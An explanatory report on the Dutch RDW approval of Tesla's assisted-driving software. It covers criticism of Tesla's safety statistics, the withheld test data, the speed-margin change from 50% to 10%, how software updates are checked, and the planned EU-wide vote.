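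NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports the objection that Tesla counted only crashes in which its cars' airbags went off, but compared them with American figures that include milder crashes. Suppose two groups of cars each have 100 crashes over the same distance, and airbags go off in 20 of the crashes in each group. Comparing the 20 airbag crashes in one group with all 100 crashes in the other makes the first group look five times safer, although the two are equally safe.

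Tesla also compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks newer safety equipment. The claim about lives follows mostly from the assumption that a Tesla with the software would replace every vehicle in the United States, including trucks and motorcycles, and that each would be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced. In its letter of November 2024, Tesla had linked to its safety report and argued that wider use of the system leads to safer roads. The company did not answer Reuters' questions.

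The next day, the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, faced questions in parliament. According to the transcript, Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, he accepted that one could question the figures and said his own staff had told him so. But he said the figures had played no part in RDW's assessment. He refused to suspend the approval or consult ETSC because he did not want to make the process political.

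RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, saying that it had relied partly on Tesla's data but had also tested the system independently (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). This does not contradict the minister, because the data RDW used came from cars driven in Europe, while the disputed statistics came from the United States.

RDW had also warned in April that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. If so, Tesla's American statistics would be weak evidence of how the European system performs, even if Tesla had calculated them properly. For the same reason, the American investigations would be weaker evidence against the European version, although testers could still use them to choose what to test, such as driving into glare.

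The criticism therefore weakens Tesla's claim to be ten times safer much more than it weakens RDW's approval. Outsiders can't confirm how little weight RDW gave to the statistics, because the assessment is not public.

### What remains unpublished

RDW hasn't released its list of test scenarios, the number of failed runs, the results of comparing cars with and without the software, or its definition of a relevant incident. It says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval and that the law limits what it can disclose. Karremans offered to look at what he could share with parliament but promised nothing specific.

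In August, Reuters described emails in which Tesla pressed RDW to keep all documents from the safety review out of public view. Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* reports that Tesla feared exposing commercial secrets, and that RDW said it had decided independently to protect them. Authorities in six other European countries, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, also declined to release their information. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, argued that publishing the tests and analysis would be in the public interest.

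Tesla has a reasonable case for keeping its weights, training methods and detailed designs secret, but a weaker one for withholding black-box results, which describe only what the car did. Euro NCAP publishes the speeds, distances and pass marks of its tests without revealing any manufacturer's software. RDW could publish similar details, although a full list of scenarios might help manufacturers tune their systems to the tests.

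Without such results, the approval shows only that RDW, a public authority with access to the car, the documents and Tesla's European data, concluded that the system met the requirements. It doesn't establish a crash rate. Other countries and the public have to trust that the tests were hard enough and that RDW interpreted them correctly. RDW has to trust that drivers will supervise the system about as well as was assumed in its evidence.

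### When Tesla changes the software

In April, RDW approved a setting that let the driver tell the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. On 3 November, it approved Tesla's request to reduce that maximum to 10%, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) that the setting now returns to zero whenever the car starts and that the system's European name is now Tesla Assisted Driving.

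On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the old setting allowed 75 km/h and the new one allows 55. In an emergency, with half a second's delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 38 metres to stop from 75 km/h and about 22 metres from 55.

Before Tesla asked for the change, Germany had said it would support approval across the EU if Tesla changed the name and limited the speed margin to 10%. Sweden, France and ETSC had also objected to the old setting. No published test result explains Tesla's request. A black-box test could have confirmed that the car drove at 75 km/h when the driver chose the setting, but people had to decide whether a driver-assistance system should allow this.

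RDW assessed the update and found that it would not harm how the system worked or how the car drove. RDW did not amend the original approval because it still covered the system under the same conditions. RDW informed the nine other EU countries that had recognised the approval by then.

An engineer can easily check a new limit by reading it in the software and confirming with a short drive that the car obeys it. A retrained network is much harder to check, because any part of its behaviour may have changed. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to manage software updates and to work out whether an update affects an approved function. If it does, the authority must decide whether the old approval still holds or new tests are necessary.

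That procedure relies on the manufacturer to recognise which updates matter. The best available check on a retrained network is to repeat a broad set of simulated and physical tests, including ones that seem unrelated to the change. RDW has not published which of its 1,000 runs it would repeat, or how different a network must be before RDW asks for a new assessment.

### The vote on 15 December

RDW reported around the start of December that no relevant incident since April had required RDW to intervene. NodoZone points out in *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) that the system may still have made mistakes that drivers corrected. RDW gave no new figure for distance driven and did not report how often drivers took over, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from its statement.

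By then the Netherlands and eleven other EU countries allowed the system. The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, in which the member states vote, decides for the whole EU. Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee had discussed the system twice without voting. The draft agenda for 15 December mentions a possible vote for the first time.

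Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that France will vote in favour of authorising the technology, and Italy has also expressed support. Elon Musk expects approval during the month. But Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety-related changes before EU-wide approval.

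In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objects to extending hands-off driving to cities and country roads across Europe based on one national decision. It had asked RDW whether anyone tested the system in other member states, and how RDW knew it would be equally safe on their roads. RDW has so far answered that the 1.8 million kilometres were driven in Europe, but hasn't said how many were driven in each country. Member states could ask for that breakdown before they vote.
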